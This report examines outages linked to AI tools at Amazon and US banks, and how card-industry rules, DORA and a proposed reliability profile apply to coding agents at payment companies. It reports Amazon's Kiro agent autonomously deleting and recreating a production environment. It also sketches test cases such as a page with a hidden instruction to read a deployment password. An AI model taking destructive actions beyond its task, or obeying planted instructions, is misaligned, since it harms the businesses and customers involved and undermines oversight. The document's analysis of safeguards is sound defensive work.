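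A payment company would need to change some of Cloudflare's settings. Changes of up to ten lines normally get one general reviewer and the coordinator, while any change to a security-sensitive file gets the full set of reviewers. The company should add files that always count as high risk, such as the currency table, to the security-sensitive group. It should also require a second person's agreement to override a block on any of them, since an engineer in a hurry to release a fix is most likely to override it.

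## Outages at Amazon and US banks: what part AI played

Between December 2025 and November 2026, reporters and officials linked AI to three sets of outages. Human and AI code review covers changes that arrive as pull requests, but much of the trouble in these outages seems to have begun elsewhere. At Amazon's cloud business, an agent reportedly deleted part of a live system. At Amazon's shop, an engineer followed bad advice from an AI tool. At US banks and government agencies, hurried repairs of security flaws that AI had found may have caused some of the failures. None of these organisations has confirmed that agent-written code caused an outage.

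### Kiro and the 13-hour interruption

In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing unnamed Amazon employees, reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused an interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, two months earlier. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* relays their account that Kiro was working autonomously, ran into a problem and chose to "delete and recreate the environment", the setup on which a service runs. The interruption lasted 13 hours.

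According to a repost of the newspaper's article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, the employees said nothing had stopped the agent because Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineer also did not need the second person's approval that such a change would normally require.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI, and blamed a misconfigured role. In AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on to do a job. Amazon said the interruption affected only one service in one of its 39 regions, Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending on AWS. It also said no customer had contacted it about the interruption. Amazon neither confirmed nor denied in this reply that Kiro had deleted anything.

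Amazon and the Financial Times also disagree about the number of outages. The newspaper counted at least two AWS outages caused by Amazon's AI tools, according to GeekWire, and Amazon said the claim that a second event affected AWS was entirely false. But according to the reposted article, Amazon told the newspaper that the second incident had no impact on a "customer facing AWS service". Something may therefore have gone wrong inside the company without any customer noticing.

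### An agent with an engineer's permissions

The two accounts differ on who was to blame, but they are compatible. The employees described an agent that chose a destructive repair, and Amazon described a role that permitted too much. If both are right, a narrower role would have prevented Kiro from deleting the environment. Requiring a second person's approval would have given that person a chance to ask why the repair required the deletion. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

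Amazon argues, correctly, that a misconfigured role could cause the same trouble with any developer tool or with a person typing commands, but this understates the risk an agent adds. An engineer may hold an excessive permission for years without using it, because most engineers would consider it reckless to delete a live system to fix a small fault. An agent that tries possible repairs until one succeeds is more likely to use whatever permissions it has.

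By default, Kiro requests authorisation before it acts. The request goes to the engineer who started the agent, so no second person has to approve the action. Amazon said the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. Stripe avoids the problem by running its agents on isolated machines that can't reach production.

In payments, deleting and recreating an environment could do harm that outlasts the outage. For example, an agent with an engineer's permissions might trace repeated failures in a payment company's charging service to a damaged database, delete it and create an empty one. The service would start working again within minutes, but the idempotency keys for recent charges would be lost with the old database. If a shop's software then retried an $80 charge whose reply it never received, the server would find no record of the key and charge the card again, without raising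 the error rate.

A payment company should give each agent its own identity, with permission to read production logs but not to change anything. If the agent finds a repair, it can propose the exact command for a second engineer to approve before a separate program runs it. Amazon's phrase, "mandatory peer review for production access", could mean that a colleague reviews each action or only the decision to grant access. If colleagues review only the access decision, an agent with approved access can still delete the wrong database.

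Waiting for a colleague at three in the morning prolongs an outage, so it may make sense to let one engineer restart a server alone. Deletions still warrant the wait, because a payment company can usually recover more easily from an extra ten minutes offline than from missing records.

### Two bad days at Amazon's shop

On 2 March 2026, customers of Amazon's shop saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and on 5 March many could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports losses of about 120,000 orders on 2 March and 6.3 million on 5 March. Amazon's public statement does not include these figures. At the time, the company attributed the 5 March outage to "a software code deployment", according to Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*.

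The shop's technology leaders discussed the outages at their weekly meeting on 10 March. The Financial Times reported that a briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the causes. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts that the newspaper had seen two versions of the note, and that the reference to AI had been deleted from the later one. CNBC, which also obtained internal documents, reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, had acknowledged that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established.

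Amazon responded in a public statement that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki page. Amazon did not say which outage this was, so nobody outside the company can tell how many orders were lost in it.

The reported note and Amazon's statement could both be accurate, though they seem to contradict each other. The note covered a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, while the statement covered outages within about a week. They also use different categories, since a change is AI-assisted but not AI-written if an engineer types in a setting that an agent recommended. Neither difference explains why someone removed the line.

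Amazon has said that it has seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools. The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* points out that the company gave no data to check this claim. Settling the question would require comparing the number of incidents per thousand changes with and without AI, for changes of similar difficulty.

IT Brew's *What to do about troubles with AI-generated code*, written after the Amazon outages, cites a Veracode finding that 45% of AI-generated code contains security vulnerabilities. This figure is not evidence about what happened at Amazon, because a vulnerability is a weakness an attacker might use, and code can have many of them without ever causing an outage. Veracode also sells tools that look for vulnerabilities, so it benefits when the figure is high.

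### Advice from an outdated page

The distinction between AI writing bad code and AI giving bad advice matters a great deal for safeguards, because advice can reach production without passing any of the checks on code. If an engineer acts on the advice by running a command or changing a live setting, there may be no pull request, CI run or reviewer. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about Amazon's cloud, was sceptical of the distinction, and customers who can't check out have no reason to care about it either.

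Here is how that might happen at a payment company. The instructions on an internal page from 2023 are to resend any payout file that seems stuck on its way to the bank, because the bank rejects any file number it has already received. In 2025 the company moves to another bank, which doesn't check file numbers, and nobody updates the page. One morning a file containing $3 million of payouts appears stuck. The engineer on duty asks an agent what to do, and it answers that resending is safe. The engineer resends the file, but the first one had arrived, so the shops get $6 million.

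An engineer who had opened the page might have noticed the date or the old bank's name, but the agent's answer left both out. The answer was also fluent and specific to the problem, which makes it easier to trust than an old wiki page. An agent that answers questions about live systems should give the age and owner of every page it relies on, and should check the page against a current source. In this example, that source could have been the payout program's settings, which would have listed the new bank.

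Better documentation can't prevent every error, since a large company will always have some outdated pages. Amazon updated its internal guidance afterwards, but it also conceded that its systems had let one team's error affect more than it should have. Fixing that second problem is more useful. The program that sends payout files could block a file from being sent twice unless another person confirms that the bank never received it. This check would protect the company from bad advice, whether it came from an agent, an old page or a colleague.

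The rule files that guide coding agents can go out of date in the same way. At Stripe, where three agents share them, one outdated rule can mislead all three. A team that changes how refunds work should update the rule in the same pull request, and a reviewer should ask for the update if it's missing.

### Ninety days of "controlled friction"

Amazon responded to the outages with a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 "Tier-1" systems, which directly affect shoppers and include ordering and payments. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, quotes Treadwell as promising "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the shop. Each change to a Tier-1 system needed two reviews. Engineers also had to document their changes in an internal tool, and the code had to pass automated reliability checks based on the company's central engineering rules.

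Amazon denied a separate report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. The denial is consistent with the reset, which reportedly applied based on the system being changed, not on whether AI had been used. Basing the rule on the system is better because a program can determine which system a change affects. Engineers may disagree about whether a change was AI-assisted, and those in a hurry have a reason to say it wasn't.

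The automated checks are probably the most durable safeguard. A second reviewer helps if they know the system, but requiring extra approvals for 90 days also creates a queue, and reviewers with a queue read faster. A deterministic check applies the same standard to every change, however long the queue. But it would not stop an engineer from following bad advice outside the release process.

The 90 days would have ended in early June, and Amazon appears not to have published the outcome. Even a sharp fall in outages would not show that the reviews worked, because they could reduce outages just by slowing engineers down so that they release fewer changes. Suppose the 335 systems normally get 10,000 changes a month, of which 20 cause incidents, and the reset cuts this to 6,000 changes and 12 incidents. Incidents would fall by 40%, but 0.2% of changes would still cause one, so the reviews would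 not have made the average change any safer.

Luck could also make the reset look effective. The Financial Times counted four high-severity incidents in the week that prompted the meeting. If such incidents happened independently and averaged a hypothetical one a week, four or more would fall in the same week about 2% of the time, or roughly once a year. The weeks after such a cluster would usually be quieter even if Amazon did nothing. The reported trend since 2025 suggests that bad luck wasn't the only cause, but a company that introduces new controls after its worst week should compare the following months with a long period beforehand.

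### The bank outages of November 2026

JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, had trouble processing transactions for several hours on Monday 16 November 2026. Customers struggled to use their accounts online, withdraw money and make payments. In a post quoted by Asianet Newsable's *Why Are US Banks Reporting Outages?* (2026), the bank blamed "a software bug in on-premise hardware systems" and said it had found no evidence of a cyberattack. An FBI official traced the trouble to software that the bank had released earlier that day, according to a Fox Business report cited in Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage*. Transactions were posting normally by the evening.

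The outage came in the middle of a run of failures, which Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026) describes. Officials and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that an attack had caused them. The explanations on record differ a good deal:

| Outage | Cause given by the operator or officials | Specific link to security patches |
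|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, 12–13 November | A hidden defect in a network fix from the summer | Microsoft did not say what the fix was for, and ruled out AI as a cause |
| Federal Aviation Administration, 13 November | New fibre-optic cabling flooded an older network with data | None |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | A software bug | Unnamed sources and a senator's spokesperson |
| National Security Agency (NSA), 17 November | Scheduled maintenance | The director of national intelligence, on television |
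| Apple, 17 November | An internal update | None |

The evidence linking patches to an outage is strongest for the NSA. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems had failed to come back up after organisations repaired flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. He said this had happened at the NSA. AI had helped to find the PHP flaws.

The evidence about the banks is less direct. Three unnamed people told The Washington Sun that Wall Street executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI caused the outages. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays the report without independent confirmation. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner also connected badly applied patches with "banking outages", according to *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini,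 2026). JPMorgan has not publicly mentioned a security patch, and the software it released that Monday may have contained one or been an ordinary update.

Outside experts found the patch explanation plausible but unproven. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that she was fairly confident in it, but that there was "no smoking-gun explanation" (*US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*). The outages could also share a cause without being linked in the sense officials meant. If many organisations hurry to repair similar flaws in the same month, several may independently break something.

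The Treasury and the OCC were calling banks within minutes of the outage, and the OCC planned to review in detail what JPMorgan had told it, according to unnamed sources in Khaleej Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (2026). Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, called the outage "an isolated incident". The OCC also released a supervisory framework for banks' use of AI that month, according to FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*.

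### Patch now or test first

The volume of repairs has risen. Microsoft fixed about 1,400 security flaws in its October 2026 update, compared with about 170 a year earlier. According to a CNBC report that Forlini cites, Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in repairing flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model exposed.

A bank or payment company that patches slowly leaves a security flaw open, and the flaw becomes more dangerous once the patch is published. Google reported in November that attackers were using AI to work out the flaw from the patch. But a company that patches without testing may stop its own payments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent compared the disruption to a sore arm after a vaccination, in an interview reported by Radar Online's *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent Defends Bank Resilience After Outages* (2026). The comparison is fair for a delay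 of a few hours, but a patch that makes software miscalculate fees would be much more serious.

A rough calculation shows when waiting makes sense. Suppose an outage would cost a payment company $5 million and a break-in through the unpatched flaw would cost $50 million. If the company installs the patch immediately, there is a 2% chance of an outage. Two days of testing would reduce this to 0.5%, which on average saves:

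(2% − 0.5%) × $5 million = $75,000

If the chance of a break-in is p per day, two days of waiting cost, on average:

2 × p × $50 million

The two amounts are equal when p is 0.075%, or about one in 1,300 per day. If attackers are already using the flaw and the daily risk is 1%, waiting costs $1 million, so the company should patch at once. If the daily risk is only 0.01%, waiting costs $10,000, and the company should test first. These figures are invented, but a company can make its own estimates calmly before an emergency.

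Most flaws probably fall into the second group. According to Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck, 1,363 of about 100,000 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 (1.4%) were known to have been exploited. The true share is higher if some attacks have gone unnoticed. A company that treats all 100,000 as emergencies will take unnecessary risks with its own systems and have less time for the few dangerous ones.

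Even an urgent patch can go through a short staged rollout with little delay. At 500 payments a second, sending 1% of them to patched machines for two minutes would usually reveal a fall in the approval rate from 90% to 85%, and a server that failed to restart would be noticed sooner. Installing patches separately also helps. If 20 patches each have a 1% chance of breaking something, there is an 18% chance that at least one will, and engineers who installed all 20 together won't know which to remove.

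A short rollout would not have exposed Microsoft's defect. The company's president, Brad Smith, said that software updated four months earlier had interacted with a new update and a shift in network traffic. Each part had presumably looked fine alone. For faults like that, a company depends on limiting the damage and recovering quickly.

The public accounts of these outages concern flaws that AI found, not patches that agents wrote. At Checkout.com, though, HAL already prepares security updates. Amit Shah, who runs InstaLILY AI, told Forlini that the person approving a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches." An agent could attach a list of those systems if the company has dependency maps like Adyen's.

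### What carries over to a payment processor

Limits on an agent's production permissions apply directly to payment systems, because excessive permissions are dangerous in any system. So do the practices of checking advice against current settings and deciding in advance which flaws justify an emergency patch.

An outage at a payment processor would have different consequences. Cost Explorer only reports what customers have spent, so losing it for 13 hours didn't make anyone's bill wrong. A shopper who couldn't check out at Amazon could buy the same thing the next day. When a payment processor fails, it may have thousands of payments in progress, including some that the banks have completed but the processor hasn't recorded. Besides restoring the servers, engineers then have to find out what happened to each payment before anyone retries it. If the outage lasts more than a day, the idempotency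 keys may have expired.

Outage counts also leave out wrong charges, so a processor shouldn't judge its coding agents by uptime alone. Payment software should stop when its records disagree, even though stopping counts as an outage.

JPMorgan's problems also delayed payments for customers of Bank of America, Wells Fargo and US Bank, although those banks said their own systems were working normally or not directly affected. A payment processor also depends on other institutions, and their outages can expose faults in its code that were barely noticeable before.

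The faulty retry loop, for example, charges a customer twice only when a payment succeeds but the reply arrives too late or not at all. Suppose a processor sends 100 payments a second to one large bank, and this normally happens to one payment in 10,000. In three hours, about 108 customers pay twice. If the bank then slows down and 5% of its replies arrive after the timeout, the same code double-charges about 54,000 customers in three hours. The processor's engineers need a switch that turns off automatic retries to a single bank, and they should test it before that bank slows down.

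## Card-industry rules and a proposed reliability standard for agents

A payment company can choose many of its safeguards, but some are compulsory. Card brands require certain checks on any code that could affect card data, and EU law sets broader rules for financial companies. Both sets of rules predate today's coding agents, so applying them to an agent's work takes some interpretation.

### Who writes the card rules and who enforces them

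The main card-industry rules are in the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, which sets baseline technical and operational requirements for protecting card data. Visa, Mastercard and other card brands founded the Council. The current version of the standard, 4.0.1, dates from June 2024 but added no requirements to version 4.0, according to the Council's *Just Published PCI DSS v4.0.1*. The Council published version 4.0 in March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT.

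PCI DSS covers merchants, processors, acquirers, issuers and any other company that handles card data or could affect its security. It isn't a law. Card brands and acquirers, not the PCI Security Standards Council, decide who has to follow it, and they enforce it through their contracts. A large processor usually hires a qualified assessor, who reads its procedures, interviews staff and traces recent changes back to their approval records.

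An assessment also covers code repositories and deployment tools if they supply code to systems that handle card data. An agent that can write to such a repository is therefore relevant to the assessor even if it never handles card numbers.

### One agent-written change under Requirement 6

Requirement 6, one of twelve in PCI DSS, covers secure software. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to make the charging service retry failed payments three times and log each failure. The agent's code wrongly creates a new idempotency key for every attempt and logs the whole request, including the customer's full card number.

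| Provision | What the company must do | What that means for Priya's change |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2.3 | Review custom code for security flaws before release, and fix them | The review should find the card number in the log |
| 6.2.3.1 | If people do the review, use a qualified reviewer other than the author, and get management's approval | The answer depends on who the author is |
| 6.5.1 | Document the reason, security impact and approval, test the change, and plan a return to a secure state | The plan must cover card numbers already in the log, which a revert won't delete |
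| 6.5.3 | Separate test environments from production with access controls | The agent's machine must not have open access to production |
| 6.5.4 | Separate roles so that only reviewed and approved changes go live | The agent should not be able to release its own code |
| 6.5.5 | Keep live card numbers out of testing, unless the test environment has full card-data protection | The agent should test with invented cards |

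These provisions give the company several chances to catch the logged card number, and the Council's advice on code review mentions keeping sensitive data out of logs. They offer much less protection against the idempotency-key error, because the required review covers security vulnerabilities and the required tests check that a change doesn't weaken security. A retry that charges a customer twice for $80 shoes exposes no card data, so it could happen even if the company followed every provision in the table.

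The ban on live card numbers is also easy to break by accident. If Priya pastes part of a production log containing a real card number into the ticket, the agent reads it, and the number reaches both a test machine and the company that runs the model. A deterministic check can catch most of these cases, because the last digit of a card number is calculated from the others. The ban would not have applied to ACI's $2.3 billion test, which used bank account details rather than card numbers.

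### Author, reviewer and approver

PCI DSS requires the company to review, test and approve Priya's change, whether a person or an agent wrote it. Assessors have to work out how the standard's rules about people apply to an agent.

They first have to decide who wrote the code. If the agent is the author, Priya can review the change herself, but if Priya is the author because she gave the instructions, a colleague has to review it. Treating Priya as the author fits the purpose of the rules better, since the Council explains that separating roles forces a dishonest employee to find an accomplice. Checkout.com follows the same logic in banning requesters from approving their own changes.

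Even under the first reading, Priya could not release the code alone, because a manual review also needs management's approval. That approval can come from anyone with formal responsibility for releases who is neither the author nor the reviewer. The release therefore needs at least two people under the first reading and at least three under the second.

The Council accepts manual reviews, automated ones or a mixture, but it requires independence and expertise only for manual reviews by "individuals". An AI review most naturally counts as automated, so a company that replaces its human reviewer with an AI one would no longer have to show that the reviewer is independent of the code's author or understands secure coding. This exemption made sense for conventional scanners, which apply fixed rules and can't misunderstand a task, but it makes less sense for a language model, which may miss the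 same problems as the author.

Some assessors may be stricter. *Code Reviews*, an article by the PCI assessment firm SecurityMetrics, states that someone other than the author must review the code, whether the process is manual or automated. The article cites the rule by its number in an older version of the standard, so the firm may read the current version differently. An assessor who took this view would still have to decide whether a second agent running the same model counts as someone else.

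PCI DSS is clearer about who must approve a change. Provision 6.5.1 requires documented approval by "authorized parties", which the accompanying guidance describes as individuals with the authority and knowledge to understand the change's impact. So although PCI DSS may allow an AI review to replace a human one, a person should still approve the release.

### What the Council has said about AI

The PCI Security Standards Council's first guidance on AI, *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (2025), covers assessors' own use of AI. It states that AI is a tool, not an assessor, and that using it doesn't change any security requirement.

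The PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles*, which Jamieson wrote in September 2025, is more useful for coding agents. The principles are guidance, not new requirements. Because an AI system cannot take responsibility, the Council advises against letting it give management-level approval. It also advises that:

- a person should be involved in the process that creates and deploys software, which should not be fully automated
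- one named individual should answer for what an AI system does
- each system should have its own limited credentials, which the company can revoke
- logs should include the system's prompts and reasoning where possible
- companies should plan for an AI system acting as a malicious insider

The Council is less clear about how closely the person has to be involved. It describes someone responsible for overseeing the process from end to end, which could mean approving each change or supervising the pipeline as a whole. For security patches, it accepts anything from a blanket approval to a separate approval for each machine, depending on the risk. A company could argue that blanket approval is also enough for low-risk code changes, which would permit automatic approval of the kind Intercom uses. That argument is reasonable for changes to a help page but weak for changes to a service that charges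 customers.

Alejandro Revilla, founder of the payment software project jPOS, thinks the guidance leaves a large gap. In *PCI DSS and the AI Agent Era*, a post he wrote with an AI assistant, he points out that PCI DSS describes access for people and conventional service accounts, and an agent is neither. He recommends treating the model's provider as a third-party service provider because it receives the company's prompts. This is clearly right if a prompt contains card numbers. The company would then have to monitor the provider's PCI compliance at least once a year, although PCI DSS doesn't require the provider to be compliant.

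The PCI Security Standards Council may address some of this in the next version. Its *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026) asked companies in June and July whether AI made it necessary to change particular requirements. Until the Council clarifies who counts as the author of agent-written code, a company should agree on an answer with its assessor in advance and put it in writing.

### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

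The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, payment institutions and most other financial companies in the EU since January 2025. Financial supervisors enforce it. Unlike PCI DSS, it covers all of these companies' technology, so a double charge matters under DORA even if no card data leaks.

DORA requires companies to record, test, assess, approve and verify every change to their systems. The European Commission's detailed rules from 2024 also require the people who approve changes to be independent of those who request or implement them. This largely resolves the problem of authorship, because Priya requested the retry change and so should not approve it, whether or not she counts as its author. The company also needs a procedure for abandoning or reversing a failed change, and it has to assess emergency changes afterwards if there was no time beforehand.

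Companies must report major incidents to their supervisor. An incident in an authorised payment service generally counts as major if it crosses two of several thresholds, such as affecting customers in at least two EU countries or costing the company more than €100,000. A bug that charges customers twice in France and Germany could cross both without any server failing. The company must send a first notice within four hours of classifying the incident as major and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. A fuller report is due within 72 hours of that notice, and a final report, including the cause, is due within a month of the fuller one. Good records of what the agent did and who approved it would make these deadlines much easier to meet.

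DORA's definition of an outside technology supplier covers companies that provide digital services on an ongoing basis, which seems to include the provider of a model that a payment company calls over the internet. If the payment company buys access through a cloud business such as Amazon's, the cloud business is the direct supplier and the model's developer may be a subcontractor. A payment company that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers probably has no supplier for the model itself.

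The company has to vet such a supplier, list the contract in a register and agree terms on security, data and termination. Stricter terms, including audit rights and an exit plan, apply if the service supports a critical or important function. The lighter terms seem to be enough for a coding agent, because payments would continue if it were unavailable for a day. A supervisor could reasonably disagree, because the agent also changes the software that processes those payments.

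Under DORA, a company that uses a supplier remains fully responsible for meeting its obligations, and its management body has ultimate responsibility for technology risk. In the US, the CFPB similarly penalised ACI even though contractors ran ACI's faulty test. A company whose agent writes code that makes a faulty charge should also expect to be held responsible, although its contract may let it recover some of the cost from the supplier.

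### A profile for a single agent

PCI DSS and DORA set rules for companies, but neither gives them a standard way to describe what an individual agent may do and prove that its limits work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal et al., 2026) proposes one. Mike Hsu, a former head of the OCC, and his colleagues circulated the working draft for comment in September. It partly addresses a gap in US guidance on model risk, from which banking agencies excluded generative and agentic AI in April 2026.

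A profile makes a limited claim that tests can disprove: the agent works reliably with a stated degree of autonomy, in a stated setting, for stated actions and under stated controls. The draft gives this example for a coding agent:

| Part of the claim | Limits |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | The agent plans and carries out work in several steps, and a person approves every merge to a protected branch and every deployment |
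| Setting | Internal "tier-2" services, with named repositories, tests and review rules |
| Permitted actions | Read code, run tests, draft code, open pull requests and comment on them |
| Prohibited actions | Merge, deploy, alter access controls or branch protection, change the build pipeline, read secrets |
| Controls | Human approval to merge, a repository token with minimal permissions, a full log |

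The claim excludes customer-facing systems, so a payment company would have to separately assess an agent working on a service that charges shoppers. This is a strength of the format, because the company couldn't use good results on internal tools as evidence that the same agent is safe on its ledger.

The example also mostly sets limits on the agent's actions rather than checking whether its code is correct. An agent could write the faulty retry loop, open a pull request and wait for approval without breaking any of these limits. A payment company should therefore add correctness tests to the profile, such as the lost-reply test for retries.

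### Testing the claim

Hsu and colleagues propose three levels of evidence. At the first, a company compiles a profile from its documents and settings without running the agent. Even this can expose problems, such as a policy that prohibits merging when the agent's token allows it. At the second level, the company tests the agent in its own environment, and at the third, an independent assessor runs the tests. The overall level is the lowest that any part of the claim has reached, so independent tests of an agent's permissions can't make up for untested human approvals.

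For the coding agent, the tests could include:

1. a ticket that asks the agent to merge its own pull request
2. a linked page with a hidden instruction to read a deployment password
3. a task that starts in an internal tool but requires a change to the checkout page, where the agent should stop and ask
4. a build server that fails halfway through the work

Some conditions are floors, which the agent must meet however well it does elsewhere. In the coding example, one floor rules out any attempted catastrophic action, so the agent can fail even if a control blocks the attempt. This is sensible because the control might fail next time.

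As with Moneybot, one successful run is weak evidence of reliability. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that no accepted standard exists for how much testing is enough. An agent that attempts a prohibited action in 1% of runs could easily pass a few dozen tests, but if it ran once for each of the 1,300 changes Stripe merges a week, it would make about 13 such attempts weekly. Testing therefore can't replace the permissions that block those attempts.

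### When a profile lapses

The coding agent's profile expires after one month, or sooner if the agent's model, tools or controls change materially. A new model is the clearest example because, even with the same company instructions and permissions, it may interpret the instructions differently or try harder to get around an obstacle.

An update can also improve the average result while making one important task worse. For example, the old model might handle 95 of 100 past payment tasks correctly and the new one 97. The new model fixes four of the old failures but fails two tasks that the old model passed, including the lost-reply test. A company that compares only the totals would adopt the new model and reintroduce the double charge. It should compare the results task by task and keep using the old model until the new one passes every test that involves moving money.

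This only works if the company controls when the model changes. It should request a fixed version from the provider rather than a name that always points to the latest release, and ask for enough notice before the provider retires that version. PCI DSS is of limited help because its change rules cover components in the production environment, and assessors may disagree about whether a new model behind a development tool is one of them. The Council's *AI Principles*, however, recommend validating AI systems throughout their deployment.

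Frequent retesting could become expensive, since companies also change their agents' tools and instructions. Hsu and colleagues leave open which changes need a full retest and which only a partial one. Companies could reasonably start by running every test after adopting a new model, granting a new permission or removing a control. After adding a read-only tool, they could run only the tests that involve it and those that try to provoke prohibited actions.

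### The inattentive sign-off

A tired reviewer can satisfy most of these rules by clicking a button. An assessor who examines Priya's change will find a reviewer's name, an approver's name and two dates, whether the reviewer spent 40 minutes on the code or ten seconds. The company can therefore pass its assessment with a review that makes customers no safer, and the reviewer takes the blame if something goes wrong.

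The Council recognizes that reviewers get tired, and its guidance recommends keeping changes small, paying attention to reviewers' workload and choosing reviewers who know the application. It also says manual review should aim to be "effective at discovering security vulnerabilities". But a company that follows the standard in the usual way mainly has to show that it carried out the required steps. The workload advice is optional, and a named approver has a reason to read carefully but may not have the time.

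Hsu and colleagues have a better answer, which is to make the company prove that its reviewers approve attentively. They would examine how long approvals take and how often people edit or reject the agent's proposals. They would also plant faults to see how many the reviewers catch, as Checkout.com could do with HAL's pull requests. If the logs show people approving by reflex, the agent moves to a higher autonomy tier whatever the company's policy says, because nobody is really supervising each action.

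Approval times alone are weak evidence, since a reviewer can leave a page open without reading it. Catching planted faults is harder to fake, but a company needs to plant many of them to measure the catch rate precisely. If one reviewer catches 12 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. If a team catches 120 out of 200, the range narrows to about 53% to 67%, which is precise enough to act on. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds need testing in real companies and that staff need protection from being punished for the results. Reporting results by team would give some of that protection.

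PCI DSS does not prevent an assessor from asking for these results alongside the approval records. For code that moves money, a company should collect them even if no assessor asks, and the planted faults should include wrong amounts and duplicate charges as well as security flaws.
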